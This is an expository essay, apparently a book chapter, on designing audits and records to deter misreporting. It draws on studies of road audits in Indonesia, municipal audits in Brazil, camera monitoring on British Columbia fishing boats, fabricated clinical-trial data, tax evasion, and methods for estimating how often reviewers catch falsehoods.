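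People on the watch list nevertheless tell the truth. A lie would gain them $10,000 − 0.16 × $50,000, or $2,000 on average, but it would also lower their chance of getting off the list that year from 0.2 to 0.04, because only a reviewer's mistake would clear a liar. In good standing, a lie is worth $6,000 a year, so if reporters care as much about later years as about this one, being in good standing is worth about $21,400 more than being on the list. Lying while on the list therefore costs about $3,400 in lost chances to return to good standing, more than the $2,000 it brings.

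In the long run, about 286 of the 1,000 reporters are on the list and honest, while the other 714 are in good standing and lying. The agency carries out about 129 reviews a year, which would deter nobody if they were spread evenly over all reports.

The rule's weakness is that good standing is attractive because it lets people lie at low risk. If nobody lied in either group, an honest reporter would have little reason to prefer good standing, except to avoid the bother of being reviewed. So the rule can produce some honesty at review rates that would otherwise produce none, but it can't make everyone honest at those rates. Reporters exploit it by lying until the agency catches them, reporting honestly until it clears them and then lying again. A company might also escape the list by closing down and registering under another name.

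Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found a version that needs fewer reviews. The regulator moves firms into the closely watched group at random and releases them only after an inspection shows that they comply. On the figures above, the agency could move 8% of people in good standing onto the list at random each year and review only those on the list. It would get the same 286 honest reports from about 57 reviews. But the other 714 reporters could lie without risk that year, and few overseers could defend that in public.

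*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested Harrington's model in a laboratory. Participants moved between two groups with different inspection probabilities and fines. Compliance changed less sharply than Harrington's model predicts, and a simple model of imperfect reasoning explained the difference. An overseer should therefore expect a gradual response rather than a sudden switch between lying and honesty.

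Field data on compliance don't establish that firms comply for Harrington's reason either. *Regulatory Dealing* offers another explanation, that the agency tolerates violations in some areas in return for better compliance in others. Overseers can also step up their review within a single report, as the fishery described in the next section does when a sample of a boat's video doesn't match the skipper's log.

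### How many items to check when one party holds them all

Nuclear inspectors face a different problem. One state controls all the items they might check, and proving one falsification exposes the state. The inspectors therefore want to find at least one falsified item if there are several. If they check n of N items with a catch rate of c, the chance that they catch any particular falsified item is nc/N. All x falsified items escape with a probability of about (1 − nc/N)^x, as in the earlier formula for repeated falsehoods. Setting this equal to β, the accepted chance of missing everything, gives the sample size

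n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/x))/c.

If 10 of 1,000 items are falsified, the catch rate is 0.8 and the inspectors want a 90% probability of detection (so β is 0.1), they need 1,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/10))/0.8, or about 257 checks. This number depends heavily on x.

| Falsified items (x) | Checks needed for 90% detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Impossible |
| 2 | 855 |
| 5 | 461 |
| 10 | 257 |
| 20 | 136 |

A single falsified item can't be found with 90% probability, because even checking everything would find it only 80% of the time.

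The inspectors don't know x, so they have to assume a value. In safeguards, they can divide the amount of material that would matter by the amount in a typical item. If a state would have to empty ten items to get a dangerous quantity, ten is a sensible assumption. The state can respond by emptying a few items completely. It can also take a little from many, which lowers c because each discrepancy is too small to notice.

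The figure of 257 is only coincidentally close to the 250 reviews that deter misreporting in the running example. If 10 of the agency's 1,000 reporters lie independently, 257 random reviews will very probably catch at least one. But each liar faces a detection probability of only 0.21, and catching one does not expose the other nine. The safeguards rule is right for a company that files 1,000 test results and loses its license over one proven fabrication, but the agency should use g/F for 1,000 separate companies.

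### Road audits in Indonesia

Field experiments on higher review rates are rare, mostly because researchers can't easily measure lies that reviewers miss. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, avoided this problem by measuring the truth separately. He studied 608 villages in Java, each about to build a road with a government grant, typically about $8,800. The villages had to account for all the money they spent, and officials could steal some of it by reporting more materials or labor than they had used.

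Government auditors would normally have audited about 4% of the projects. In subdistricts that Olken chose at random, villages learned before construction began that an audit was certain. After construction, his engineers dug samples out of each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. To allow for normal losses, they built four short test roads and measured how much material disappeared when nobody was stealing.

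Villages that were not promised an audit could not account for 27.7% of their reported road spending, compared with 19.2% in villages that were. The difference is 8.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.4, but it falls to 4.8 points in one of Olken's three versions of the calculation. The estimates are steadier, at about nine points, when they include smaller works such as culverts. The threat of an audit seems to have produced the effect, because the engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages with an additional audit during construction did no better than the others.

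Theft fell by about 30% when the review probability rose from 0.04 to 1, a real but modest improvement for a 25-fold increase. Olken's evidence suggests that a low catch rate and weak penalties limited the effect of auditing every village. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but mostly breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts or tenders that hadn't followed the rules. These may be suspicious, but they seldom prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were also rare. Where the village head faced an election within two years, and so had more to lose, Olken estimates that missing spending fell to about 6%.

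The auditors did not check who was hired to build the road. In villages expecting an audit, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on it. Among all households, 30% had such work. Olken thinks this hiring was probably another form of corruption, though relatives might simply have been more reliable workers. If he is right, choosing which parts of a report to check has the same weakness as choosing which reports to check.

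Audits may also have weakened other checks. Olken had invited more villagers to the meetings where officials explained their spending, which made little difference on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalyzed the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that such participation substantially reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but found no such effect in audited villages. Villagers may watch officials less closely if they expect the government to do it.

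### The risk that reporters perceive

The villagers in Olken's study knew their risk of being audited because the auditors told them. Most reporters have to guess, and the deterrence condition depends on their guesses about r, c and F rather than on the true values. If the agency reviews a quarter of all reports but its reporters believe that it reviews a tenth, they all lie. The agency then catches a fifth of them, but correcting their belief this way is expensive.

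Brazil's municipal audits show how people form such beliefs. From 2003, the federal comptroller's office chose municipalities by public lottery, usually 60 at a time, and sent teams of 10 to 15 auditors to examine how they had spent federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities audited for the first time with others in the same lottery that had been audited before. Both groups had the same chance of being drawn in that lottery, but auditors found 7.9% fewer acts of corruption in the previously audited municipalities.

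The chance of an audit during a mayor's term was hard to predict, because an average lottery selected about 1.3% of municipalities and the number of lotteries varied from one to seven a year. Mayors could therefore learn about the risk from an earlier audit, and Avis and colleagues conclude that they raised their estimate after one. An audit of a neighboring municipality had a similar effect, reducing corruption by 7.5%, but only where a local AM radio station could report it. According to a local blog, when one mayor's arrest was announced on the radio, the mayor of a nearby town left in a small plane.

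The mayors may instead have learned that the penalties were serious. An earlier audit raised the likelihood of a police operation or a conviction by about 20%. A model in which mayors learn about the consequences of an audit fits the data about as well as one in which they learn how likely an audit is. The mayors might also have learned to hide corruption better, which would lower the auditors' count. Avis and colleagues tested for this and found no support.

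#### Announcing the rate

Telling reporters the true review rate increases deterrence only if they underestimate it. An agency that reviews 10% of reports while everyone believes it reviews 30% would lose deterrence by correcting them. Avis and colleagues simulated a policy that informed every municipality about audits of its neighbors. In the simulation, the policy had only a modest effect because some mayors raised their estimates of the audit rate while others lowered theirs.

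Keeping the review rate secret is still a poor long-term policy. Reporters who talk to each other will eventually notice how few of them have been reviewed, and they will have less reason to believe the agency when it announces a higher rate. An agency that reviews enough reports to deter lying should say so, provided it has committed to carrying out the reviews.

A regulator can warn firms by penalizing one of them publicly, as well as by publishing a review rate. Shimshack and Ward (2002), who studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills, suggest that a regulator may gain credibility with every firm by making an example of one. The other firms learn about the penalty and the regulator's willingness to impose it, which they can't learn from a published review rate.

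#### Hiding the selection

The agency should normally keep the selected names secret until everyone has filed. If it announces in advance which 250 people it will review, those people tell the truth and the other 750 can safely lie. Announcing only the review rate can keep all 1,000 honest.

If the agency can do only 100 reviews, announcing a 10% review rate to everyone deters nobody. It can deter some reporters by choosing slightly fewer than 400 at random and telling them that it will review 100 of them. Each of these reporters then faces a review probability just above 0.25 and tells the truth. The others still lie, as they would have under the 10% rate.

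Brazil's comptroller tried something very similar in an experiment by Zamboni and Litschig, which Avis and colleagues describe. In May 2009 it told 120 municipalities that it would draw 30 of them for audit a year later. This raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points, and the share of their procurement processes involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%. The experiment can't show whether municipalities outside the pool behaved worse because they felt safer, so it doesn't settle whether an overseer gains by concentrating its reviews in this way.

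#### Behavior after a review

A person who has just been reviewed may expect another review soon or may feel safe for a while. Among mayors in Brazil, the first reaction seems to have been stronger than the second. Danish taxpayers also reported more income after an audit, in an experiment that the next section describes. If a review misses a lie, however, the reporter can learn that false reports sometimes pass. With a catch rate of 0.8, one reviewed liar in five goes undetected.

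The improvement may not last or reach everyone. Avis and colleagues cite research on Puerto Rico, where audit reports published just before an election reduced municipal corruption, but the effect had faded by later rounds of audits. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim studied bureaucrats in Brazil rather than mayors. The only short-run improvement they found was in managerial practices. It lasted four years and occurred only in highly corrupt municipalities, even though the law provides for severe sanctions against corrupt bureaucrats too.

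In the Brazilian lottery, the comptroller also left each audited municipality out of the next three draws, a number later raised to twelve. This spread the audits more widely, but a mayor who knew the rule could tell when the risk of an audit was zero. Putting every reviewed reporter straight back into the draw would prevent this, though the same people would sometimes be reviewed twice in a row.

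## Keeping records that show a report to be false

The catch rate depends largely on records, because a reviewer who has only the report can do little more than check its arithmetic and judge whether it is plausible. Becker observed that cash suits illegal trade because it leaves no record of the transaction, whereas checks are better for legal trade. Receipts can settle disputes, so honest traders keep them and dishonest traders avoid them. Good records also protect honest reporters from false alarms.

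### What a record needs

The company in the earlier example ran ten safety tests, failed one and reported nine passes. If its test machine prints a slip as each test ends, the record is made before anyone has decided what to report. If managers instead write up the tests at the end of the year, they can make their notes match whatever they plan to file.

The set of slips also has to be complete. Nine genuine slips match a report of nine passed tests even if a tenth slip is missing. If the machine numbers the slips, a reviewer who finds 1 to 6 and 8 to 10 knows that number 7 is missing.

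Someone other than the company should hold the slips, or at least a copy. An outsider is a good record keeper only if its interests differ from the reporter's. A supplier pays less tax by understating a sale, and its customer pays less by overstating the same purchase, so an auditor can check their books against each other. This check doesn't work as well for an employer and a worker who both save tax when wages are paid in cash, because their interests are the same.

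Altering or destroying a record should be difficult, or at least should cost a misreporter as much as leaving it alone. At the agency's review rate of 0.25, a misreporter who keeps the records expects to lose 0.25 × 0.8 × $50,000, or $10,000. If the agency cannot prove misreporting without records and the fine for missing records is only $5,000, a misreporter who shreds them expects to lose $1,250. To remove this advantage, the fine for missing records must be at least c × F, or $40,000. But if 2% of honest people lose their records, about five of the 250 people reviewed each year would also be fined $40,000, so the agency would do better to require a second copy elsewhere.

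Records must also last until the review. If reviews fall evenly over the three years after filing but companies discard their records after one year, reviewers will have no records to compare with the report in two-thirds of cases. The catch rate drops from 0.8 to about 0.27, and the agency needs 750 reviews a year instead of 250.

Finally, a reviewer must be able to match the record to the report item by item, because the totals can agree even when individual items differ. If a company runs ten tests, then omits one that failed and invents one that passed, its report will list ten tests and the testing machine's counter will also read ten.

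### Cameras on fishing boats

A fishery in British Columbia has a monitoring system with most of these properties. It covers boats that use hooks or traps to catch groundfish, which live near the seabed. The industry and the Canadian government began monitoring every trip in April 2006 (Stanley, Olsen and Fedoruk, 2009, *Independent Validation of the Accuracy of Yelloweye Rockfish Catch Estimates*). Each boat has its own quotas for several species and can lease or sell them. A skipper fishing for halibut also hooks yelloweye rockfish and needs quota to cover them, so throwing them overboard unrecorded saves money. Quotas would be worth little if skippers believed others could do this secretly.

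Before 2006, inspectors verified the fish that boats landed, but nobody had reliable figures for the fish that crews threw back. *Validation of Catch Estimates for Select Species* (Gravelle, 2015) explains that the rules required boats to discard species outside their license, and that skippers had no incentive to report these discards accurately. Observers on every trip would have cost too much, since many boats had a crew of one or two.

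In the new system, the skipper's logbook is the report. Cameras film the side of the boat whenever the crew hauls in gear, a satellite receiver logs the boat's position every ten seconds, and sensors on the winch show when the boat is fishing. When the boat unloads, an independent validator counts and weighs the catch and takes away the hard drive. A contractor then checks all the sensor data for fishing that the skipper left out of the log. Within two weeks, it also picks about 10% of the trip's hauls at random, and its reviewers count the fish in the video of each one.

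If the counts agree closely enough, the logbook becomes the official record for the whole trip, including the events nobody watched. If they don't, the government can correct the log or order a review of all the video. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *The commercial groundfish integration program* confirms that the skipper would pay for the full review, which isn't automatic. The skipper may also have to take and pay for an observer on later trips.

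Reviewing a small sample is better at catching repeated misreporting than a single false entry. On trips with up to 14 fishing events, reviewers watch one. If a skipper falsifies all 14 entries, the review is certain to check a false one, but if only one of the 14 is false, the chance of checking it is 1 in 14, or 7%.

The designers took the limits of each record into account. Reviewers often can't tell rockfish species apart on video, and most rockfish die even if the crew releases them, so the rules require boats to keep every rockfish. Reviewers then need only confirm that none went overboard, and the validator identifies the species on the dock. Skippers log their catch as a number of fish, while the quota is in kilograms. The average weight of yelloweye varies so much from trip to trip that comparing the number logged with the weight landed wouldn't reveal whether the skipper had dumped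 fish after logging them. Validators therefore count the rockfish as well as weighing them, which is slow and costly, especially when the fish are alive.

### How closely the logbooks match the video

*Monitoring bycatch* (Stanley, McElderry and colleagues, 2009) reports that boats made 1,274 trips with 24,916 fishing events in the year to March 2009, and that reviewers watched 2,968 of those events. In the reviewed events, skippers had logged 8,099 yelloweye rockfish and reviewers counted 8,101. The totals were this close partly by luck, because the logs were 44 fish short in the fishery's outside region and 42 over in its much smaller inside region, and these errors almost canceled.

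The fishery's managers had worried that skippers might cheat in two small steps. A skipper could log 5% too few fish, dump another 5% before landing, and stay within the tolerance both times. If everybody did this, the true catch would exceed the reported catch by 10% or more. Underlogging is unlikely to be common, because the logs match the video. Dumping is also unlikely, because skippers logged 72,384 yelloweye over the year and validators counted 72,152 on the dock, a difference of 0.3%.

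Stanley and colleagues also used the video to estimate the total catch, by multiplying the average count per reviewed event by the number of events. The result was 71,666 fish, close to both official totals, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52,000 to 94,000, so this estimate alone couldn't have revealed a 10% shortfall. They call the discrepancies modest wherever the video estimate was higher than the official one. But in the outside region, the video estimate exceeded the logged catch by 20% for boats targeting rockfish and by 28% for boats targeting dogfish. Both gaps are within the margin of error, but unreported discards would produce gaps like these.

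Fishers who helped design the system had predicted little cheating. They said honest skippers already found it hard to count fish accurately enough to pass the audit, so a skipper who deliberately left out even a few would risk failing it.

The results are less consistent for other species. Gravelle examined the year to February 2012 and found that reviewers had seen seven of 322 bocaccio, another rockfish, go overboard, while the logs recorded no bocaccio discards. The numbers are small, but the skippers were required to keep those fish.

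### Events that reviewers could not watch

All of this depends on reviewers being able to watch whichever events they draw. In the year to March 2009, 6% of trips had no review. Some equipment had failed, and some skippers had neglected to turn it on, especially in the early years. On other trips, reviewers rejected some events because the lighting was poor or water or slime covered the lens, and drew others instead. Nobody systematically recorded the reasons, so Stanley and colleagues could not check for suspicious patterns.

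The contractor began to record rejected events in 2011, and Gravelle analyzed the first year's data. Reviewers rejected 104 events and reviewed 2,023. In 50 of the 104, the cause was a gap in the data, a poor image or poor lighting at night, any of which a skipper could have arranged. These 50 events involved 33 of the 191 boats, and 26 of those 33 had only one each. Gravelle concluded that far fewer than 50 were likely to be deliberate.

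That seems right for the fleet as a whole, but her figures understate the problem on the most suspicious boats. Two boats had between four and six data gaps each, which she puts at 2% to 3% of the events they fished. Reviewers tried to watch only a tenth of those events, so they couldn't have found gaps in the rest. The gaps come to more than a fifth of the events they tried to watch on each boat. For the same reason, the fleet probably had around 900 unwatchable events that year rather than 104.

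The rule for replacing an event is the weak point. If reviewers simply draw another event when they can't watch the first, a skipper can cover the lens while discarding fish and cut the chance of being caught from 7% to zero on a 14-event trip. The contractor could review several extra events for each one it can't watch, or treat the event as a failed comparison unless faulty equipment was the cause. Either rule would occasionally penalize skippers for bad luck, but it would give them a reason to keep the lens clean.

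Records can also disappear after they leave the boat. The government's database had no video counts for 28 trips, although the cameras had failed completely on only six. The counts for the other 22 trips, which included 464 fishing events, had probably failed to upload or been deleted by mistake. Skippers did not cause this loss, but the reviewers' counts could no longer be used to check the logs for those trips.

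### Patient data behind clinical trials

Researchers who submit a clinical trial to a medical journal usually send averages and other summaries but keep the underlying record, a spreadsheet of each patient's measurements. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, measured what an editor gains by asking for the spreadsheet. Carlisle, then an editor of *Anaesthesia*, examined all 526 randomized trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020.

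He found false data in 67 (44%) of the 153 trials for which he had patient-level data, and in 6 (2%) of the 373 for which he did not. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought the falsehoods were bad enough to justify retracting the paper had it already been published. There were 40 zombies in the first group and 3 in the second.

A typical paper gave Carlisle about ten averages and measures of spread for the patients' initial characteristics, while a typical spreadsheet had about 4,600 cells. He colored the cells to expose repeated values, looked for sequences that recurred down a column, and studied the final digits. Fabricators often copy blocks of patients or repeat runs of numbers, which leaves patterns even though no single value looks wrong. The researchers supplied these spreadsheets, so a sufficiently detailed record can reveal fabrication even when it comes from the fabricator.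 Such records would be less effective against someone who knew Carlisle's methods and generated the patient data with statistical software.

#### How much of the gap is selection

Until early 2019, Carlisle asked for a trial's data only when something had made him suspicious, such as copied text or an author with a record of false data, so he would have expected to find more false data in the trials with spreadsheets. But only 16 of those 153 trials date from that period. In March 2019 the journal began asking for data with every trial from seven countries. From then on, he found false data in 59 of 137 trials with spreadsheets (43%) and 2 of 75 without (3%), almost the same gap as in the full set of trials.

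Choosing by country could still have produced the gap if trials from the chosen countries were worse. The journal said it chose the countries that submitted the most manuscripts, yet its list included Iran and Turkey, with eight trials each, and left out France, with 21. Carlisle's statistical analysis accounted for a trial's date but not its country.

His detailed counts allow a fairer comparison. The table includes every trial from the five countries that submitted the most, with or without a spreadsheet, so the choice of trials within a period can't affect it. (His table and text differ by one or two trials overall.)

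| Country | False data found before March 2019 | False data found from March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 4 of 47 | 23 of 49 |
| South Korea | 2 of 61 | 5 of 26 |
| India | 1 of 27 | 7 of 17 |
| Japan | 0 of 19 | 2 of 16 |
| Egypt | 5 of 25 | 7 of 7 |
| All five | 12 of 179 (7%) | 44 of 115 (38%) |

Carlisle had spreadsheets for 7% of these trials in the first period and 86% in the second. The share he judged to contain false data rose more than fivefold in the same five countries, so selection can explain only a small part of the original gap. Access to the spreadsheets must explain the rest, unless researchers in all five countries became much less honest within about a year or Carlisle became much more suspicious.

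The second possibility is harder to dismiss, because he made every judgment himself and knew where each trial came from. He acknowledges that he may have been biased against trials from China and Egypt, and may have missed false data from Japan and South Korea. His definition of false data also covers honest errors, so 44% is not a rate of misreporting.

Carlisle missed some false data even when he had the spreadsheet. In one trial he did not notice repeated sequences of numbers until the paper's fourth revision, and the authors then explained that a medical student had made up the data. Three trials by the same researchers shared some patients, with their ages, heights or weights changed. He noticed this only when he compared the three spreadsheets, which he could do because he had kept them.

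#### Later work on the same journal

Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* between March 2019 and March 2020. They found failures of research integrity in 62 trials, because of false data in 51 (24% of all the trials, compared with Carlisle's 29% for the same period). They drew on the journal's investigations from the time, so their result does not independently confirm Carlisle's.

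An editor can learn little about a trial's data from the paper alone. Bramley and colleagues found that the worst trials all came from single centers and tended to have fewer authors, but they could find no other reliable way to distinguish them. Identifying them often required patient-level data, which is frequently unavailable after publication. Carlisle found that most trials with false data had unremarkable summary statistics, so an editor who requested spreadsheets only when the averages looked odd would miss most of them.

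Bramley and colleagues also examined the public registrations in which researchers state their plans before a trial. Researchers had registered 93% of the trials in advance, but had adequately described only 79% of the main outcomes, 48% of the secondary outcomes and 5% of the analysis plans. If a registration leaves out the analysis plan, a reader can't use it to show that the researchers changed their analysis after seeing the results.

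Carlisle found false data at a high rate, but the authors lost little when he did. About a third of these trials later appeared in print, mostly in other journals, and he had classed 15 of them as zombies. *Anaesthesia* had great difficulty getting universities to investigate. An author who can submit a rejected trial elsewhere loses little besides time when caught, however good the record is.

### Income that other people report

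In Denmark, employers and banks report most income directly to the government. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment that measured how more than 40,000 taxpayers reported the rest. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the others. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

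According to a working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, auditors found that people evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that third parties reported and on 37% of the income that only the taxpayers reported. Because third parties reported 95% of all income, overall evasion was about 2%. Nearly 90% of that evasion came from the other 5% of income.

The earlier audits and the threatening letters both led people to declare more self-reported income. Neither affected income that third parties had reported, presumably because there was almost nothing left to correct. This supports the first explanation given earlier, that taxpayers who are seldom audited are honest because other people's records would expose most of their falsehoods without an audit.

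The gap between 0.3% and 37% doesn't measure the effect of records alone. People with a lot of self-reported income are often self-employed, and some may have chosen that work because it makes evasion easier. Auditors also find it harder to trace income without a record, so the true evasion rate on this income was probably above 37%. Even so, Danes declared well over half of the self-reported income that auditors could establish, which suggests that conscience or caution still limits evasion.

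### Falsehoods that move to unrecorded matters

A record raises the catch rate only for the items it covers. Suppose the agency's reporters can gain $10,000 by falsifying either their sales or their costs. Good sales records give a catch rate of 0.8 for false sales, but the catch rate for false costs is only 0.1. At a review probability of 0.25, a lie about sales just breaks even, while a lie about costs still gains $8,750 on average, so reporters will falsify their costs instead.

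*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) describes this happening in Ecuador. The tax authority compared firms' declared revenues with information from third parties and notified firms whose figures were too low. Many amended their returns, and those told the third-party estimate raised their reported revenue to match it. But they also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every additional dollar of revenue. At a tax rate of 25%, the added costs reduced the tax on each extra dollar of revenue from 25 cents to one cent.

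Some of those costs may have been real, because a firm that hides sales may also have hidden the purchases behind them. Either way, the authority gained almost nothing, because it had good evidence about the firms' sales but much less about their costs, and tax depends on the difference between the two. Danish employees have less room to adjust their reports this way when employers and banks supply most of the information on their tax returns.

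Federal rules in the United States limit how long truck drivers may drive before resting. Drivers used to record their hours on paper, which was easy to falsify. Since December 2017, most have had to use an electronic device that connects to the engine and logs driving time automatically. Scott, Balthrop and Miller found in *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (2021) that compliance with the limits improved after the change, but accidents did not fall, and inspectors recorded more unsafe driving, such as speeding. Drivers who can no longer hide extra hours have a stronger reason to cover the distance faster.

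The new logs may have succeeded as records without improving safety as much as hoped, because a driver can speed without falsifying a log. Drivers can also still make some of the old false entries. The device detects when the truck is moving, but the driver enters whether time at a standstill was work or rest. If a driver spends two hours loading and logs them as rest, the engine data can't show that the entry is false, though a warehouse's delivery records might.

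Before paying for a new record, an overseer should therefore ask what else the same people could falsify, and how much they would gain. Recording sales is still worthwhile if false cost claims bring in less money than false sales reports, or take more effort. If they are just as profitable, the overseer needs records of both sales and costs.

### The costs of keeping records

Better records can pay for themselves by reducing the number of reviews needed. If they raise the agency's catch rate from 0.4 to 0.8, it needs 250 reviews a year instead of 500 and saves $250,000. With 1,000 reporters, records are therefore worth having if they cost less than $250 per report. More expensive records may still be worthwhile if the agency can't afford the extra reviews, or if the catch rate without them is so low that no number of reviews would deter anybody.

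Monitoring the British Columbia fishery costs about Can$2.6 million a year, which is roughly Can$2,000 a trip and just under 4% of the value of the catch. The industry pays about three-quarters of it. The total includes the dockside checks, which existed before the cameras. Industry and government have considered reviewing 5% of events instead of 10%, but Stanley and colleagues warn that skippers would know they were less likely to be caught. Managers would see more logbooks fail the audit, but not how far the logged totals differed from the true catch. The video would still give an unbiased but less precise estimate of that catch.

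Storage costs less if reviews happen soon. The fishery's reviewers choose which events to check within two weeks of unloading, and once a trip passes review, its unselected recordings are much less likely to be needed. Deleting them immediately would still be a mistake, because a later discovery may give reviewers a reason to check them.

Records that can show a report to be false also reveal private information about people who report honestly. A boat's position data reveals where its skipper finds fish, so Stanley and colleagues published a map that showed only areas where at least three boats had fished. An acquaintance may be able to recognize a patient in a spreadsheet from age, height and weight alone. Random review limits the intrusion, because nobody watches about nine-tenths of the fishery's video. An overseer can reduce it further by leaving records with an independent custodian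 who opens only those selected for review.

Confidentiality can also hide the absence of a genuine record. Carlisle recounts that journals retracted two papers on COVID-19 because most of their authors could not see the "confidential" patient data, which a company called Surgisphere held. When data are confidential, a journal can have an independent analyst inspect them without publishing them, and reject the paper if nobody is allowed to see the data.

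Reviewers' time is often scarcer than storage. Carlisle spent more than 24 hours on one spreadsheet of 536 rows and 91 columns, and he found its copied segments only after sorting it by age, height and weight. The journal had requested it only in the month it published the trial, after five revisions of the paper. By the end of his study, a new trial was arriving about every two days. He suggested automating part of the work and employing a part-time analyst.

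If reporters know that nobody will open a record, r is zero and the record deters no one, however accurate it is. Collecting more records can even weaken deterrence by taking money from reviews. From 2011 onward, the fishery's contractor recorded its reasons for rejecting events so that someone could look for tampering. But the government had not adapted its database to accept these reasons, so Gravelle had to get them from the contractor.

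## Measuring the catch rate and keeping reviewers honest

A good record makes it possible to prove that a report is false, but a reviewer may still miss the falsehood or keep quiet about it. So far we have assumed that the agency knows its catch rate is 0.8. A real overseer has to estimate that rate, and its ordinary audit results are poor evidence of it.

### Why audit results don't reveal the catch rate

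Suppose the agency reviews 250 reports at random and proves 20 of them false. If q is the share of all reports that are false, reviewers will on average prove a share q × c of the reports they open, so

q × c = 20/250 = 0.08.

Many pairs of numbers fit this equation.

| Catch rate (c) | Share of reports that are false (q) | False reports among the 250 | Missed | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
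| 0.8 | 10% | 25 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 50 | 30 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 100 | 80 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 200 | 180 | 0.025 |

The agency would have the same 20 findings in every row, because it files a missed falsehood as an honest report. Yet a $10,000 misreport only breaks even in the first row and pays well in the others. To tell these cases apart, the agency needs information that ordinary reviews don't produce.

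### Planted errors

The most direct way for an agency to measure the catch rate is to give reviewers reports it knows are false. For example, it could prepare 50 false reports, with the records a reviewer would expect, and mix them with real ones without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers prove 40 of the 50 false, the estimated catch rate is 0.8.

With only 50 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is wide, running from about 0.67 to 0.89. At a catch rate of 0.67 the agency needs a review probability of 0.2/0.67, so a cautious designer plans about 300 reviews a year instead of 250, at an extra cost of $50,000. A larger test would narrow the interval. If reviewers caught 160 of 200 planted falsehoods, the lower limit would rise to 0.74 and the agency could plan 271 reviews, saving about $29,000 a year. Reviewing the additional 150 planted falsehoods would cost at least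 $150,000, which would take more than five years to recover.

A bigger worry is that the plants may not resemble real misreports. Suppose that half of the 50 contain altered receipts, of which reviewers catch 24, and half contain invented suppliers, of which they catch 16. The average is still 0.8, but misreporters who know that invented suppliers are caught less often will invent suppliers. The catch rate for those is 0.64, which requires 313 reviews, and with only 25 trials the true rate could be as low as 0.45. The agency should therefore plan for the kind of falsehood its reviewers catch least often, though the test covers only the kinds its designers thought of.

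The test also needs some reports that the agency knows to be true. Otherwise a reviewer who marked every report false would get a perfect score. Reviewers must not be able to recognize the test reports, or they will check them more carefully than the rest.

### Two reviewers on the same reports

An agency that can't make convincing fakes can have two reviewers examine the same real reports separately. Suppose the first proves 40 false, the second proves 30 false, and 24 reports are on both lists. The second reviewer's 30 findings then serve as a test set for the first, who caught 24 of them, a catch rate of 0.8. The second caught 24 of the first reviewer's 40, a catch rate of 0.6. If the first reviewer found 40 false reports with a catch rate of 0.8, there were about 50 in all.

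| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found it | 24 | 16 |
| First reviewer missed it | 6 | 4 (estimated) |

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate of how many falsehoods both reviewers missed assumes that the reviewers are independent, so that a falsehood one misses is as likely as any other to be caught by the other. Reviewers with the same training and the same records seldom meet this condition. If there were another 20 falsehoods that neither could see, the counts on both lists would be the same, but the total would be 70 and the true catch rates only 0.57 and 0.43. An agency that relied on the first reviewer and planned 250 reviews would then have a detection probability of 0.14, and would need 350 reviews to reach 0.2.

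Specialization causes the opposite error. If one reviewer looks only at sales and the other only at costs, they will never find the same falsehood, and both will appear to catch almost nothing, however good they are. Something similar happened at the IRS when two groups of examiners independently screened the returns of people with more than $30 million of income. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, says that the IRS's specialists in very wealthy taxpayers generally picked out different potential problems from the regular examiners. The comparison is more useful for learning what the regular examiners overlook than for estimating their catch rate.

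A second set of records can take the place of a second reviewer. In 1976 the IRS had examiners audit a sample of taxpayers without the W-2, 1099 and similar forms, then compared the forms with the examiners' findings. For every $1.00 of unreported income the examiners found, they missed another $2.28 that was on the forms, according to the IRS's *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016*. They had caught about 30% of the total. For years afterward, when examiners found unreported income without the help of such forms, the IRS typically multiplied the amount by 3.28. This was a bold step because the figure came from income that somebody else had reported, and examiners may well do better or worse at finding cash that nobody reported.

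### Comparing examiners with each other

The IRS's later method uses differences among examiners. Suppose the agency randomly assigns reports to two reviewers, and the first proves 10% of theirs false while the second proves 5%. Since both received the same mixture of reports, the second catches half as many falsehoods as the first. This comparison gives the ratio of their catch rates but not the rates themselves. If the first reviewer catches 80% of false reports, then 12.5% of all reports are false and the second catches 40% of them. If the first catches 50%, then 20% of all reports are false and the second catches 25% of them.

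Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, built a statistical model on this idea, which he called *detection-controlled estimation*. He used audits of 2,267 returns from 1982 and 3,050 from 1985. One equation describes how much income a taxpayer hides, depending on such things as income, tax rate and whether the taxpayer owns a business or a farm. The other describes what fraction of it the examiner finds, anywhere from none to all. A return with no findings can then come about in two ways, so its probability is

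P(honest) + P(evaded) × P(examiner found nothing).

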